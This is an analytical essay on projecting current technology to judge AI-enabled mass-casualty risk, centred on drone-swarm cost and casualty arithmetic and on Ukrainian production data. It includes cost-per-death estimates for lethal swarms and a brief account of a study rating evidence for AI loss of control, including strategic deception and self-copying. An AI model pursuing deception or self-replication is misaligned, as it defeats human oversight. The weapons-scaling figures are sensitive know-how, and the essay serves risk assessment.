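# Judging future AI-enabled catastrophic misuse by projecting present technology forward

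## What does it mean to project present technology forward to judge a future catastrophe?

Assessors often judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) could someday help people kill on a catastrophic scale by asking what existing machines could do if they became cheaper, more numerous or more autonomous. Their answer is a projection, a claim about future harm derived from the measured properties of present technology.

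Small drones are one example. In 2018 an online marketplace offered drones with cameras from 30 dollars each, and Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, used that price to begin a calculation about killing everyone on Earth. A billion such drones would cost 30 billion dollars, well under the 100 billion that Turchin treats as the most a superpower would pay for a single weapon. The remaining question is whether someone could exterminate a population with them.

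The price answers very little of that question. It shows that a cheap flying camera exists. Military trials have shown somewhat more, since the United States has launched a swarm of 103 small drones from aircraft and the drones coordinated with one another. Saying that a 30-dollar armed drone could find people without a pilot is already a further claim about what can be built.

Whether the attack is plausible depends on whether someone could produce a billion drones, deliver them and get them past the victims' countermeasures, meaning changes in defence, law or behaviour that reduce the harm a device can do. People worldwide bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020, so a billion would equal 200 years of sales at that rate. Turchin acknowledges that his first model leaves out both defences and the attacker's motives.

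The likelihood of the attack also depends on whether someone with the means chooses to carry it out. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke argue that a state will not necessarily buy a technically feasible weapon in quantity or use it, particularly if it already owns weapons that are at least as destructive.

### What counts as catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology by a state, group or individual to cause mass death or comparable damage. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, distinguishes misuse from accidents, such as a faulty self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, and from systemic harms, such as falling wages, which result from the actions of many people rather than any single agent.

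Authors disagree about how many deaths make an event a catastrophe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) counted an event that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, but not one that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars. They left the range between vague, reasoning that their book did not need a precise cut-off. Maas and colleagues needed one because projections about weapons tend to fall in that range, with deaths in the hundreds of thousands or low millions. They set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions, over a period of anywhere from minutes to a few years.

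A few invented events show how much depends on the choice.

| Hypothetical attack | Maas and colleagues | Bostrom and Cirkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 dead in one city | Not a catastrophe | Undecided |
| 2 million dead in one region | Not a catastrophe | Undecided |
| 2 million dead across several regions | Catastrophe | Undecided |
| 10 million dead across several regions | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
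| Few dead, 10 trillion dollars lost worldwide | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe |

The last row matters for attacks through computers and connected devices, whose damage may be financial. Bales notes that the WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. That is tens of thousands of times too small to qualify. Bales uses a stricter standard than either of these, existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ten million deaths would not meet it unless the damage also permanently destroyed that potential.

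Some of the public disagreement about drones comes from these definitions. The essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* describes some classes of autonomous weapon as "scalable weapons of mass destruction" and an emerging catastrophic risk. Maas and colleagues conclude that drone swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, but they accept that swarms could in principle inflict mass casualties on cities. The atomic bomb killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima. A swarm that killed as many would be a weapon of mass destruction but would fall far short of a million deaths. The two sides also differ over how far swarms could grow, but comparing their verdicts first requires knowing what death toll each has in mind.

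### The forms a projection takes

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as cost, output or capability, beyond its last data point. For example, forecasters projected that consumer drone sales would rise from about 5 million in 2020 to 9.6 million in 2030. A common tool for projecting costs is the learning curve, or Wright's law, which holds that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

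The example of the billion drones takes a different form, the scale-up argument, which multiplies what one existing device can do by the number that someone could make or control. Campaigners rely heavily on this argument. The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* argues that as these weapons spread, large quantities become more likely to reach someone who wants to cause havoc, and that scalability then gives that one person the power of many. The multiplication only works up to the bottleneck, the scarcest requirement of an attack, which limits the attack's size even if everything else improves. Maas and colleagues consider the reply that each drone might kill dozens of people instead of one, so an attacker would need fewer of them. They answer that the supply of munitions would then become the limit.

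Projections also combine components that already exist separately. Turchin reasons that software like a self-driving car's would let a drone operate without a pilot. But the components have to be compatible, and he reports that the best such systems at the time weighed kilograms and drew around 500 watts, which made them impractical for small drones.

People who argue by analogy use the history of an earlier technology as a guide to a new one. Some American scholars, for example, predict that military uses of AI will prove "as irresistible as aircraft". Maas and colleagues, who quote that prediction, counter it with cases in which states and activists slowed or contained several kinds of weapon, including blinding lasers and radiological weapons, to a degree that few people had imagined a few years earlier. The conclusion of an argument by analogy therefore depends largely on which precedent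 its author picks.

Most published projections mix these forms, and all except analogy need an existing device or component to measure. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before Hiroshima. An assessor in 1933 would have had no bomb whose cost or output they could project forward.

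### Plausibility as a standard

Projections seldom yield a probability that anyone would defend, so people who make them often claim only that a route to harm is plausible. In the plainest sense, "plausible" means consistent with present evidence. Bales asks only that a route be plausible enough to deserve further study, and compares his approach to NASA's planning for space missions. NASA's analysts look for failures plausible enough to explore or guard against, without having to prove that any will happen.

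His model is also conditional. He assesses the danger assuming, without argument, that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to keep up. Turchin's manuscript also ends with conditions, including that drones cost less than a dollar each and that defences lag behind attackers. A reader who doubts these conditions can accept all the reasoning and still think the catastrophe unlikely.

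An argument can also be improbable as a whole even if each step is plausible. Bales's argument needs three claims to be true: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that the total will be large enough for a catastrophe. If each claim had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. That may be ample reason to study the danger, but it is a poor reason to expect a catastrophe.

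Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) set out an explicit procedure for scoring plausibility in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They base the score on the quality of the evidence and the direction in which it points, and leave likelihood out. They apply the procedure to loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. They distinguish this from misuse, but the procedure would also apply to misuse.

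They began with eight properties that the theoretical literature ties to loss of control, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself, and gathered 19 empirical studies of them. Three of the authors then rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, covered the whole of that property, and produced findings that would hold outside the test setting. Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

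A single "insufficient" rating makes a study's evidence speculative, whether the study found signs of a property or found against it. Otherwise, mostly cautionary ratings make the property weakly plausible if the study found signs of it and weakly implausible if the study found against it. Mostly reasonable ratings make it highly plausible or highly implausible. The authors then weighed the studies of each property together. The two studies on self-copying pointed in opposite directions, so they rated that property speculative. They rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", and they stress that this does not mean unlikely.

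They leave out likelihood for practical reasons. Most of the studies do not discuss probabilities, and an exact figure would be hard to justify, whereas other people can inspect a judgement about a study's quality. This is useful because someone who disagrees with the verdict can find the rating responsible, change it and see how that affects the verdict. The ratings also show which kind of evidence is missing, which here is mainly tests that resemble real deployment. Under this scheme, weak evidence is a reason to look for more, which guards against dismissing a grave risk because research on it is young.

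The drawback is that a verdict such as "weakly plausible" can't be used in the usual risk calculation. Risk is generally the product of probability and magnitude (Baum 2009, *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*), and "weakly plausible" can't be multiplied by ten million deaths. Nobody can use it to decide which of two weakly plausible attacks deserves more money, either.

The scheme also doesn't remove personal judgement, because the ratings depend on it. Uuk and colleagues tested this by working out how a stricter and a more generous rater would have scored the same studies. The verdict on agency, the capacity to plan and act autonomously, ranged from speculative to highly plausible. The verdict on situational awareness, a system's grasp of what it is and its circumstances, ranged from highly implausible to weakly plausible, so even the direction of the verdict depended on the rater.

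Another difficulty is that, as the authors concede, responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic tests for the most dangerous properties. This is probably a bigger problem for misuse than for the authors' own subject. Nobody can stage a realistic trial of a mass killing with drones, for example. A route to catastrophe could therefore remain "weakly plausible" indefinitely because ethical limits prevent researchers from testing it, whatever the actual danger.

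Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, take the opposite view of likelihood. After reviewing how analysts use the word, they conclude that plausibility combines a likelihood with a judgement about the knowledge behind it, and that careful users should state both. They recommend imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single figures. An assessor of the drone attack might put its chance over ten years between one in 100,000 and one in 500 (invented numbers) and add that the supporting knowledge is poor. This is the better practice for anyone who has to compare risks, because readers who see only the word "plausible" will supply their own likelihood. It does take more work, and such a wide range may look like an admission of ignorance.

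### Other methods, and who uses projections

Scenario analysis works through one or more described futures to see how events could unfold, usually without assigning probabilities. Maas and colleagues use it in the second half of their chapter to set out six ways AI in or around nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also works through imagined attacks. A scenario can include politics, mistakes and reactions that measured trends don't include.

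Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' probability judgements, so an ordinary opinion survey does not qualify. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, 73% of the AI researchers asked about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, had substantial or extreme concern. It was unclear from their answers whether they thought this outcome especially likely or especially disastrous.

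The people who use projections have different decisions to make. Campaigners against autonomous weapons use them to argue for legal limits, most visibly in the "Slaughterbots" films of 2017 and 2021, which dramatise attacks by small drones. Armed forces use them to prepare. In 2020 the US Navy was discussing tactics for "super swarms" of up to a million drones. 80,000 Hours compares possible catastrophes to advise people on which problems to spend their careers on. Regulators have to divide staff and money between risks. Uuk and colleagues observe that they already do this differently, with South Korea's AI safety institute including loss of control in its remit while its American counterpart concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

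A naval planner can rehearse against a drone swarm just because one is plausible, since the exercise wastes relatively little if the swarm never comes. But a regulator choosing between drones and engineered pathogens on a fixed budget needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely to kill a million people.

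## How is such a projection built, step by step?

Turchin's manuscript on drone swarms is the fullest published example. He estimates the cost of attacking everyone alive, compares it with what a superpower would pay, and then lists the other conditions the attack would require.

### From a 30-dollar drone to a military budget

Turchin rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and counts one drone per person, assuming that a drone that destroys itself can kill only one person. At 30 dollars each, the drones would cost 300 billion dollars.

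Besides ignoring defences and motives, this model assumes that every drone kills and that delivery costs nothing. Turchin admits that both assumptions are unrealistic. The small drones of 2018 could fly for about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres, so he expects the vehicles carrying them to cost more than the drones. At 100 grams each, the ten billion drones in his model would weigh a million tonnes.

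These simplifications, which include free delivery and no defences, all make the attack look cheaper than it would be, so his first result is fairly solid. Even with them, the estimate of 300 billion dollars is three times his ceiling of 100 billion for what a superpower could afford. He bases that ceiling on the cost of the largest military programmes, such as a new series of American nuclear submarines. Turchin concludes that drones posed no global risk in 2018.

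The same simplifications weaken his argument about the future. Dividing 100 billion dollars by 10 billion drones gives a target price of 10 dollars each. If drones become that cheap, we know only that a superpower could buy them. Because the calculation omits delivery and defences, it can show that an attack is unaffordable but not that one is affordable.

### The learning curve

Turchin thinks a 10-dollar drone is feasible, since the cheapest smartphones already sold for 20 dollars. He then estimates how much further economies of scale could lower the price. He cites a forecast that people would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021 and that sales would double every two years. He uses an online calculator, which gives a sevenfold fall in unit cost for a thousandfold rise in production. Starting from a bulk price a little under 10 dollars, he arrives at about 1.30 dollars per drone. Tens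 of billions of drones would then cost around 100 billion dollars.

The calculation relies on Wright's law, which in symbols is:

C₂ = C₁ × (X₂ / X₁)^(−b)

Here X₁ and X₂ are cumulative production at two dates, C₁ and C₂ are the unit costs at those dates, and b measures how quickly cost falls as production grows. Turchin doesn't state b, but it follows from his two numbers. If cost falls to a seventh when production rises a thousandfold, then 1,000^(−b) = 1/7, so b = log 7 / log 1,000, or about 0.28. A thousandfold rise is almost exactly ten doublings, and each doubling multiplies unit cost by 2^(−0.28), or about 0.82, which is a fall of about 18%.

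The 18% comes from a general engineering formula, not from the price history of drones. Small changes in this percentage greatly change the projected price over ten doublings, as the table shows for a drone that starts at 10 dollars.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Total fall after a thousandfold rise | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9-fold | 3.50 dollars |
| 18% (Turchin's implied rate) | 7-fold | 1.43 dollars |
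| 25% | 17.6-fold | 0.57 dollars |

Ten doublings at two years each take twenty years, so ordinary consumer demand would not bring the thousandfold rise until about 2041. That is too late for the tens of billions of small military drones that Turchin's summary places in the 2020s. To have them by then, a government would have to order most of them itself, and it would pay more for the early ones than for the last.

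Suppose that 67 million drones already exist, at 10 dollars each, and a government orders enough to bring the total to 67 billion. At Turchin's implied learning rate, the last drone costs 1.43 dollars, but the average is about 2 dollars and the whole order costs roughly 132 billion, which exceeds his ceiling. The 10 billion drones of his first model would cost only about 33 billion, so the learning curve brings that model well within budget.

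A larger problem is that the curve starts from the price of a toy, not a drone that can find people by itself. Turchin expected suitable chips to take at least five to ten years to develop, so the calculation had no measured starting price for the weapon.

### Objections as conditions

In the most useful part of the manuscript, which comes after the prices, Turchin collects the common objections to his projection, grants that each is partly true, and restates each objection as a condition the future would have to meet.

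| Objection | Condition |
|---|---|
| Drones are expensive | A basic drone costs less than 10 dollars, perhaps less than 1 |
| Drones can't fly far | They can travel over 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with the help of larger carrier drones |
| People can easily protect themselves | Drones outnumber the protected targets and can get past their defences |
| Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will arrive first | It arrives at least several years after software as good as a self-driving car's fits on a small drone |
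| Nobody would build such an army and use it on civilians | Mass manufacture is cheap, and the world sees intense conflict and arms races, cyberattacks or command errors |

This makes the disagreement easier to settle. Someone who thinks drones are too expensive can track their price instead of rejecting the whole projection. Turchin's condition about conflict is harder to track, because it requires armed forces to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians, and manufacturing data can't show whether they will.

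Some of the conditions conflict. A drone that flies 1,000 kilometres needs a different design from one that flies for ten minutes, and extending the range currently raises the price. One part that Turchin cites as a route to longer range cost 345 dollars by itself, more than ten times the price of his whole drone, though he expects mass production to make such parts much cheaper.

He is most confident about defences, which he argues lag behind new weapons because they are built in response to them. A medieval fortress was worth building because it stayed useful for decades, but a state could build a drone army in a few years, leaving the defender no time to spread the cost. He also allows for hardened targets such as warships and bunkers, where each death might take hundreds of drones. Only a few million people are in such places, so he estimates that they add about a billion drones to his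 earlier figure of ten billion.

That estimate assumes everyone else is undefended for as long as the attack lasts. Turchin argues that people couldn't stay in their basements for more than a few days, but he doesn't compare this with how long the drones could keep attacking. Elsewhere he says the drones would have to operate for days or even years, which his starting price doesn't cover either.

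Turchin concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to cause human extinction. He puts the chance at about 1%, but doesn't give a time period or derive the number from his conditions. Five conditions would give roughly that figure if each had a 40% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, but so would many other combinations. He thinks swarms are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. He notes that humanity could survive even an attack that killed nine people in ten.

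His extinction scenario also ends in an accident. It requires a delay in more general AI, large stockpiles of drones, and then a mistaken command to attack everyone, so his 1% can't be used as an estimate of deliberate misuse.

### Aguirre's estimate and the reply to it

Anthony Aguirre considered a much smaller attack in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a 2020 essay from the Future of Life Institute. He compared the cost of a drone swarm with that of a nuclear strike on a major city. He supposed that manufacturers could make armed drones for $100 each and that half would succeed, which comes to $200 per death. He doubled this to $400 to cover delivery, so killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million.

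The arithmetic is right. An attacker would need 200,000 drones costing $20 million, plus another $20 million for delivery. Aguirre wrote "kills", but Maas and colleagues, who reproduce the estimate, describe the result as 100,000 casualties, a word that usually includes the wounded.

The inputs are less well supported. Aguirre presents 100 dollars as a plausible price for near-future technology and gives no source for the 50% success rate or the doubling. His figures are much more conservative than Turchin's: with Turchin's budget of 100 billion dollars, they would give 250 million deaths instead of 10 billion.

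Maas and colleagues reply first that states already have other ways to kill on this scale. They cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb, $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. If a North Korean warhead killed 100,000 people, each death would cost between $180 and $530, a range that includes Aguirre's figure of $400. They judge that, on price alone, swarms are somewhat, but not dramatically, less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction.

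This reply works best for states that already have nuclear weapons, because they would gain little from a swarm. It is weaker for other states because, as Aguirre points out, developing nuclear weapons costs billions before the first warhead exists. Maas and colleagues accept that some governments might find drones more achievable, because they depend less on tightly controlled materials. They doubt that a terrorist group could reach a global scale or prepare such an attack unnoticed.

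Their other reply concerns supply. In 2019 the defence information company Jane's estimated that buyers worldwide would purchase over 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. At Aguirre's success rate, reaching their threshold of a million deaths would take two million drones, a thousand times the number of attack drones that Jane's expected buyers to purchase. A wealthy state could afford that many, since they would cost only 400 million dollars including delivery.

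The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because expected purchases reflect what armed forces wanted in 2019, and factories may be able to make far more. Two million is also just 40% of the consumer drones sold in 2020. Maas and colleagues concede that an attack on this scale could become feasible if the whole commercial industry switched to weapons, and that a state preparing for war against an equal might expand production quickly. Their conclusion therefore depends on governments choosing not to do either, at least in the near future. They support it by arguing that swarms would still be less destructive than modern thermonuclear weapons, so armed forces would probably add swarms to existing deterrents rather than replace them.

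### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

These calculations grew out of an argument about the first "Slaughterbots" film, which the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released in November 2017. In the film, an executive claims that $25 million worth of palm-sized drones could kill half a city. Unknown attackers later use the drones against politicians and students. At the $400 per death that Aguirre later proposed, $25 million would be enough to kill 62,500 people, so the executive's claim would be true only for a city of 125,000 people or fewer.

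Russell, Tegmark and Walsh had warned in 2015, before the film, of cheap micro-robots that could anonymously kill thousands, in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*. The film and the essays that followed it raised the possible death toll to that of a weapon of mass destruction.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), replied the following month. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he judged the film effective as propaganda and a failure as an argument for banning autonomous weapons. He accepted that the technology existed. His objection was to four further assumptions, which Robert Marks quotes with approval in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018):

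- governments will mass-produce small lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these assumptions "questionable, at best" and in some cases "completely fanciful". He was especially firm about defences, because the American government was already developing several ways to stop small drones. He also thought that terrorists could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons and that no ban would prevent this. These views are consistent, because a few crude weapons in private hands fall far short of the military stockpile that the film's scenario requires.

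In a January 2018 reply, reproduced in part in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), Russell, Aguirre, Max Tegmark and Ariel Conn argued that autonomous weapons need no individual human supervision, so a few people could launch an essentially unlimited number. They called this "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" and added that manufacturers were already mass-producing small lethal drones. According to Turchin's summary, they also argued that nations may have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain the weapons.

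The logical claim is correct about operators, since an autonomous swarm doesn't need one pilot per drone the way an army needs roughly one soldier per rifle. Aguirre's 2020 essay uses this difference to define a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person cause many deaths without an army to command. But once operators are no longer the limit, the next scarcest thing becomes the limit, which could be factories, transport or the ability to get past defences. Calling the possible number unlimited assumes that none of these sets a limit, which was the point in dispute.

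An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point extends the scaling argument by proposing to classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, partly because an attacker could enlarge a swarm until it could kill more people than any definition required. The same bottlenecks apply here.

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops low-cost autonomous drones, feared that such weapons were coming, as Russell and his co-authors did, but like Scharre he put his hopes in defence. He described defence as a hard research problem and thought countermeasures were possible only if someone funded them in time. He urged governments to fund the work early so that they could produce anti-drone systems quickly when they needed them.

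### A general template

Calculations of this kind share a simple structure:

deaths = number of devices × share that arrive × share of those that get past defences × deaths per success

Turchin's first model sets the number of devices at 10 billion and every other factor at 1. Aguirre uses 200,000 devices and one death per success, and combines arriving and getting past defences into a single 50% rate. If 80% of devices arrive and 62.5% of those get past defences, the combined rate is still 50% and the total is still 100,000 deaths. The next table varies one input at a time over an invented range and holds the others at these starting values.

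| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | 200,000 | 20,000 to 2 million | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Share that arrive | 80% | 40% to 100% | 50,000 to 125,000 |
| Share of those that get past defences | 62.5% | 1% to 100% | 1,600 to 160,000 |
| Deaths per success | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 50,000 to 200,000 |

The total reaches a million only because of the number of devices. Neither share can exceed 100%, so raising both of Aguirre's estimates to the maximum would at most double his figure. Good defences can reduce the total to almost nothing. A prediction of catastrophe therefore depends mainly on the number of devices and a reassuring one mainly on defences, which is roughly how Russell's side and Scharre divided the argument.

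Turchin's cost step also shows why defences matter. Ten doublings of production cut the cost of each drone to a seventh. If defenders stopped six of every seven drones, the attacker would need seven times as many, which would cancel the saving.

Changing one input at a time assumes that the others stay fixed, but they often move together. A commenter on Aguirre's essay said that 100-dollar drones had a range of only about 100 metres, while consumer models able to fly for kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. An assessor who lowers the price may therefore have to lower the share of drones that reach their targets. The commenter also expected the first explosions to send people indoors, which would reduce the success rate during the attack. Aguirre called this analysis highly speculative and objected that it allowed for little progress in offensive weapons. The commenter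 replied that defences would improve too.

The harm a drone can do also depends on its size. Maas and colleagues discuss visions of swarms with billions of insect-sized drones, but doubt that machines so small could do much more than reconnaissance. A projection therefore can't combine the largest imaginable number of drones with the harm that a bigger drone could do.

The share of devices that get past defences could rise or fall as the number of devices grows. Turchin expects drones in a swarm to help one another through, which would raise the share for a larger swarm. But Maas and colleagues argue that terrorists would find it hard to hide preparations on this scale, which suggests that defenders would be more likely to be ready for a larger swarm.

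As an invented example, suppose an attacker is equally likely to have 200,000 or 2 million drones, and defenders are equally likely to let through 5% or 80% of them. Suppose also that all the drones arrive and that each one that gets through kills one person. The average number of drones is 1.1 million and the average share that gets through is 42.5%. Multiplying these averages gives 467,500 deaths.

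| Relationship | 200,000 drones | 2 million drones | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders notice large swarms and prepare | 80% get through, 160,000 deaths | 5% get through, 100,000 deaths | 130,000 deaths |
| Large swarms overwhelm defenders | 5% get through, 10,000 deaths | 80% get through, 1.6 million deaths | 805,000 deaths |

The averages are the same in both rows, so an assessor who multiplies them gets 467,500 deaths each time. That is more than three times too high if defenders prepare, and a little over half the true figure if large swarms overwhelm them. It also hides the most important outcome, which is an even chance of 1.6 million deaths if large swarms overwhelm the defenders. If defenders prepare, neither attack comes near a million. To tell which case applies, the assessor has to estimate separately, for each size of swarm, the share that gets through.

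## Have the projections about drones come true?

The war in Ukraine has produced figures for many of the quantities that Turchin, Aguirre and their critics had to guess. Most come from Ukrainian officials and officers, who want money and weapons from allies and so have reason to report high output and heavy Russian losses. Russian sources also have a stake in the numbers they report, and independent checks on either side's figures are rare.

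### Consumer sales and military output

Turchin took his figure of 67 million consumer drones from *Consumer Drone Sales to Increase Tenfold to 67.7 Million Units Annually*, a 2016 forecast by the market research firm Tractica. Tractica expected yearly sales to grow from 6.4 million in 2015 to 67.9 million in 2021. Actual sales in 2020 were about 5 million, below Tractica's figure for 2015. The data company Statista, in *Volume of the global drone market from 2018 to 2029*, put sales at 8.2 million in 2024. Statista excludes some toy drones and all drones over five kilograms, which may explain part of the gap.

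Other forecasters made the same mistake. DroneLife (2017) reported BI Intelligence's prediction of 29 million sales in 2021, which was less than half Tractica's number but still several times too high. ABI Research's *Consumer Drone Shipments to Exceed 90 Million Units and Generate $4.6 Billion* (2016) gave a forecast for 2025. Six years later the firm reported that consumer sales had "decreased markedly", and in *Increasing Demand for Human-Drone Collaboration and the Maturity of 5G* (2022) it forecast shipments of 3 million small drones in 2025. *Soaring Civil & Commercial Applications Propel Drone Market to US$123 Billion* (2024) put shipments in 2024 at 1.5 million. The later counts may leave out toys, so the firm may not have cut its forecast thirtyfold.

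The slow growth forecast for consumer drone sales undermines Turchin's timetable, which had sales doubling every two years. Statista expects about 9.5 million sales in 2029. At its forecast growth rate, sales would take about 24 years to double.

Forecasts of military drones, by contrast, were too low. Maas and colleagues relied on the 2019 Jane's estimate of 2,000 attack drones bought worldwide over ten years. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, reports that Ukrainian companies made 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025 alone, 2,250 times the Jane's total for ten years. FPV drones are small, cheap drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and that usually destroy themselves in the attack.

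The two figures count different things. Jane's counted larger military aircraft, which armed forces buy in small numbers, and its forecast may have been about right for those. The error was treating them as the only drones that could attack people. No sales series in 2019 included FPV drones as weapons, so even a careful projection from that data would have missed them.

In *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026), Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council says that FPV drones appeared at the front in 2023 because artillery ammunition was short. Maas and colleagues had conceded that wartime production might grow quickly, and this proved more accurate than the forecast.

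Ukraine's drone output is still uncertain. In December 2025 the defence minister said the armed forces would receive 3 million FPV drones that year (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*). That was nearly 2.5 times the number for 2024, but a third less than the production Molloy reports. For 2026, a deputy defence minister announced one plan in RBC-Ukraine's *Миллионы дронов за год* (2026), and Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, described a larger one in UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026) reports lower totals from independent analysts and a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of Russian output.

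| What the figure counts | Year | Number | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones made in Ukraine | 2025 | 4.5 million | Molloy |
| FPV drones reaching Ukraine's forces | 2025 | 3 million | Defence minister |
| All Ukrainian air and sea drones | 2025 | About 4 million | Independent analysts |
| All Ukrainian air and sea drones | 2026 | 5 to 6 million | Independent analysts |
| All drones, Ukrainian plan | 2026 | More than 7 million | Deputy defence minister |
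| FPV drones only, Ukrainian plan | 2026 | 8 to 9 million | Firsov |
| Russian drones | Each year | 1.2 to 1.8 million | Ukrainian intelligence |

Molloy's figure for FPV drones is higher than the analysts' figure for all Ukrainian drones in the same year, so at least one is wrong. The discrepancy may arise because officials quote production capacity as actual output. For instance, the security council's claim of more than 8 million FPV drones a year refers to capacity.

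Orders offer a partial check on the plan for 2026. By October the defence ministry had signed contracts for 54% more FPV drones than in all of 2025, according to UA.NEWS's *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). The ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million in 2025. If it also ordered about that many that year, its 2026 orders would be roughly 3.7 million, less than half of Firsov's figure, though the agency isn't the only buyer.

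Drone deliveries suggest faster growth. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries reached almost 3.7 times their earlier level, a rise of almost 270%, not the 370% in the headline.

Even the highest of these numbers is far below the tens of billions of small military drones that Turchin thought possible in the 2020s. Some Ukrainian officials speak of making more than 30 million a year within a few years. At 30 million a year, building the ten billion drones in Turchin's first model would take over 300 years.

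### Price

Turchin's limit of 10 dollars applies to a small armed drone that finds people by itself. Such drones aren't on open sale, so they have no market price. Prices for consumer drones, which carry no weapons, give only a rough idea of the cost. According to Statista, they range from under 100 dollars for a light hobby model to over 1,000 for one with a good camera and obstacle sensors.

Ukraine's experience shows how much a learning curve depends on where the count begins. Molloy puts Ukrainian output in 2022 at about 5,000 drones, so the 4.5 million of 2025 were a 900-fold rise (Molloy writes "900 per cent"). At Turchin's doubling time, a rise of that size would have taken about twenty years. At his implied rate of learning, unit cost should have fallen to about a seventh of its 2022 level.

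But drone makers had been learning long before 2022, and Ukrainian manufacturers relied heavily on Chinese platforms and parts. If the count includes just the consumer drones sold in 2020 and 2024, about 13 million, then another 4.5 million should lower the cost by at most about 8%. The formula therefore predicts either a sevenfold fall or hardly any, depending on which drones count as earlier production. Turchin began with the consumer market, which is closer to the second case.

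### Casualties

Drones have become the main weapon of the war in Ukraine, if the figures are right. Molloy reports that tactical drones inflict about 80% of battlefield casualties and account for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. The security council attributes about 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. These claims are compatible, because FPV drones are one kind of tactical drone, but both describe the success of Ukraine's own weapons.

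Drones could cause a large share of casualties even if each casualty took many drones. Molloy reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or at least 2.4 million over the year. If half of them had each killed a person, as in Aguirre's estimate, they would have killed 1.2 million people. Even Ukraine doesn't claim to have killed close to that many Russians in 2025.

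A more exact ratio requires a count of Russian casualties, and the two sides have not agreed on one. The next table uses invented totals to show the range. It takes Molloy's 80% and 2.4 million drones as given and assumes that one in three casualties dies.

| Russian casualties in the year (invented) | Casualties from drones | Drones used per casualty | Drones used per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 160,000 | 15 | 45 |
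| 400,000 | 320,000 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 600,000 | 480,000 | 5 | 15 |

Aguirre estimated two drones per death, and even the lowest result here is more than seven times that. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of the drones were used for scouting or against vehicles, and soldiers under constant threat are harder to kill than unprepared civilians.

The input figures are also rough. Molloy estimates that Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024, but the defence minister's comparison implies that its forces received about 100,000 a month that year.

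The number of drones used per death also affects the cost. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, considers Ukraine's drones "almost there" by Aguirre's figure of 400 dollars per death. If a death took 15 drones, meeting that figure would mean spending no more than about 27 dollars on each, with nothing left for delivery. The claim is easier to defend if it counts only the drones sent after people, but then it understates what an army spends to get those results.

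### Interception and adaptation

Better measurements exist of the share of long-range drones that get past defences. RUSI, a British defence research institute, found in *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) that about 10 drones in a salvo of 100 to 150 reached a well-defended target, where their small payloads often did negligible damage. Across all Ukrainian strikes, less than 10% of munitions reached a target. Each drone cost $20,000 to $80,000, so a salvo cost $2 million to $12 million, or $200,000 to $1.2 million for each drone that arrived.

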